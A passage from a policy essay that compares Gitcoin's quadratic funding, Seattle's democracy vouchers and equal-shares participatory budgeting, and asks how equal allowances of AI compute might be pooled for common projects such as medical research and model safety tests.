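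Gitcoin's experience suggests that the formula needs a lot of supervision to work. Staff check projects before a round begins. To exclude false accounts, the platform has made donors link social media accounts and pay some digital tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Even among real donors, a project's popularity can be a poor guide to its public benefit. In a January 2020 round, one of the largest awards for media projects went to an anonymous Twitter account that campaigned for the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

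### Seattle's democracy vouchers

Seattle has given its residents equal shares of campaign money since 2017. In a regular election year, each eligible resident receives four $25 vouchers, which they can give to candidates for city office. Candidates must show some support and agree to spending limits before they can exchange the vouchers for cash. The money comes from a property tax.

Few Seattle residents use their democracy vouchers. The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report* shows that the city mailed about 517,000 packets of vouchers in 2025 and that 45,773 residents, or about 9%, returned at least one. Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* reports that the rate was 7.6% in 2021 and 4.7% in 2023, but that only 1.7% of adults had donated to a campaign in 2015, before the vouchers existed.

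The programme's design is partly to blame for how few vouchers are used. According to the radio station KNKX (2025), the limits on candidates' spending make it practically impossible for much more than 10% of the vouchers to be used. The city had also set aside only $9 million in 2025, although the vouchers it mailed were worth nearly $52 million, so most would have been worthless if everyone had tried to use theirs. Running the programme cost another $1.9 million, about 52 cents for every dollar that reached a candidate.

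The vouchers have changed who pays for campaigns. *The effects of public campaign funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) compares Seattle's council elections with those in other cities in Washington and California. According to an earlier abstract of the study on Election Law Blog, total contributions rose by 62% to 100% and the number of donors by 400%, all due to people who gave less than $200. The University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022) reports that more candidates also ran for office. *Do Democracy Vouchers help democracy?* (2023) estimates that the programme raised voter turnout by 4.9 percentage points.

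The new donors are still not typical residents. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, finds that the people most likely to start giving because of the vouchers belonged to groups that already gave more than others, whether grouped by race, income, age, party or past participation. Supporters of the programme point out that it has brought in donors from all over the city, and both claims can be true. Suppose 10 of 100 rich residents and 2 of 100 poor ones used to donate, and vouchers raise these numbers to 40 and 7. More than three times as many poor people now donate, but their share of all donors has fallen from 17% to 15%.

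Vouchers can nevertheless help a candidate who has few rich donors. In the 2025 election for mayor, Katie Wilson raised about $796,000 in vouchers and $229,000 in private donations. The incumbent, Bruce Harrell, raised $487,000 in vouchers and $657,000 in private donations. Wilson won by about 2,000 votes, though nobody can tell whether she would have lost without the vouchers.

Rich donors can also spend money outside the candidates' campaigns. *2025 Election Report* (Barnett, Grow and colleagues, 2026) puts this independent spending at $2.4 million in the 2025 mayoral race, up from about $900,000 in 2017, before vouchers covered that office. The candidates raised $2.7 million in 2025. The vouchers didn't prevent the increase in independent spending, though they may not have caused it. Voters still seem to think the programme is worthwhile, since 59% chose to renew it in August 2025.

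### Common projects for shared compute

People with equal shares of AI could use any of these methods. Altman's suggestion that people might donate their share to cancer research is the simplest, because it needs only a button that sends their compute to a laboratory. But donors who can't see what others are doing may give too much to one project and too little to another.

Suppose a hundred people each have an hour of AI time a day and set aside 10 minutes of it for common projects, making 1,000 minutes in all. A medical research project looking for new medicines needs 350 minutes a day, safety tests on a popular model need 400, and a local translation service needs 150. Seventy people support the medical research most. Half of them would also like the safety tests, and the other half would also like the translation service. The remaining thirty people care only about the safety tests.

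If everyone donates their 10 minutes to their favourite project, the medical research gets 700 minutes, twice what it can use. The safety tests get only 300 of the 400 they need, and the translation service gets nothing. Under the Method of Equal Shares, the seventy people who favour the medical research give it only 5 minutes each. Half of them also support the safety tests and give those their other 5 minutes, for a total of 175. The thirty who favour the safety tests supply the remaining 225, at 7.5 minutes each. The other half of the seventy have 175 minutes left, which is enough for the translation service, so the same 1,000 minutes support all three projects instead of one.

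A matching fund could also work. A government might hold back some chips and use them to add to people's donations under the quadratic formula, so that a project with many small donors would get the most. Somebody would have to check the projects first. Otherwise, two companies could each describe their ordinary business as a common project, back each other as the two project owners do, and double their compute with the government's chips.

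Few residents could judge whether a laboratory's plan to search for medicines is any good. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes one solution, which a committee that awards money for culture in Winterthur, Switzerland, tried that year. Members individually gave points to proposals, and small groups also assessed the proposals against goals the members had agreed on. An extended version of the Method of Equal Shares converted the points and the group assessments into spending power, and gave each member a receipt showing how theirs was spent. If people pooled compute this way, doctors could assess the medical projects while everyone else decided how much medicine mattered compared with safety tests.

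No one appears to have tested letting people assign parts of an equal compute allowance to common projects. Companies give away AI credits, but these usually pass between organisations rather than between people, according to the blogger hengshiou in *下一代公益,捐的可能不是錢,而是 AI 算力*. For example, AIComputeFund's *FAQ* describes a platform whose staff decide which small businesses, students and charities receive credits from its partners. The closest precedent for individual giving may be Folding@home, which has used volunteers' home computers to simulate proteins since 2000. Hundreds of thousands of people joined in early 2020 to help with Covid-19 research. But they were giving spare time on computers they already owned, and those with better computers could give more. Someone donating from a small AI allowance would have to give up compute they could otherwise use.

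Because of that difference, the city schemes may work less well for AI. A voter in Wieliczka cannot keep her 151 złoty, so she loses nothing by spending it on a park. If people can use all their AI time privately, each of them has an incentive to do so and leave the safety tests to others. Setting aside ten minutes each, as in the example, solves this only if it is mandatory, and the hundred people would have to decide together whether to require ten minutes, thirty or none.

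Someone also has to decide which projects people can choose from. Aarau's residents proposed 161 ideas, but only 33 reached the ballot. If an AI company drew up the list of safety tests, it could leave out the test it was most likely to fail, and people couldn't use their equal shares to fund that test. An open list would avoid this, but would also let in the project owners who back each other.

A safety test only produces information, however many minutes people pool for it. If it shows that a model helps people make weapons, the sixty-five people who contributed their minutes can't use more minutes to stop the company from selling the model or to make other companies run the same test. Either would take a rule that binds the companies.

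Finally, low participation can make equal shares less equal than they appear. In participatory budgeting, the money is usually shared among those who vote, not among all residents. Świecie's budget of 1.07 million złoty came to about 419 złoty for each voter, but would have been only 33 for each inhabitant. If nine of the hundred people voted on the 1,000 minutes, a participation rate like Seattle's, each would direct about 111 minutes instead of 10. The scheme could instead hold back the other 91 people's minutes, as Seattle does with unspent voucher money. But chip time, unlike money, cannot be saved for the next election, so somebody would have to choose a default use for it.
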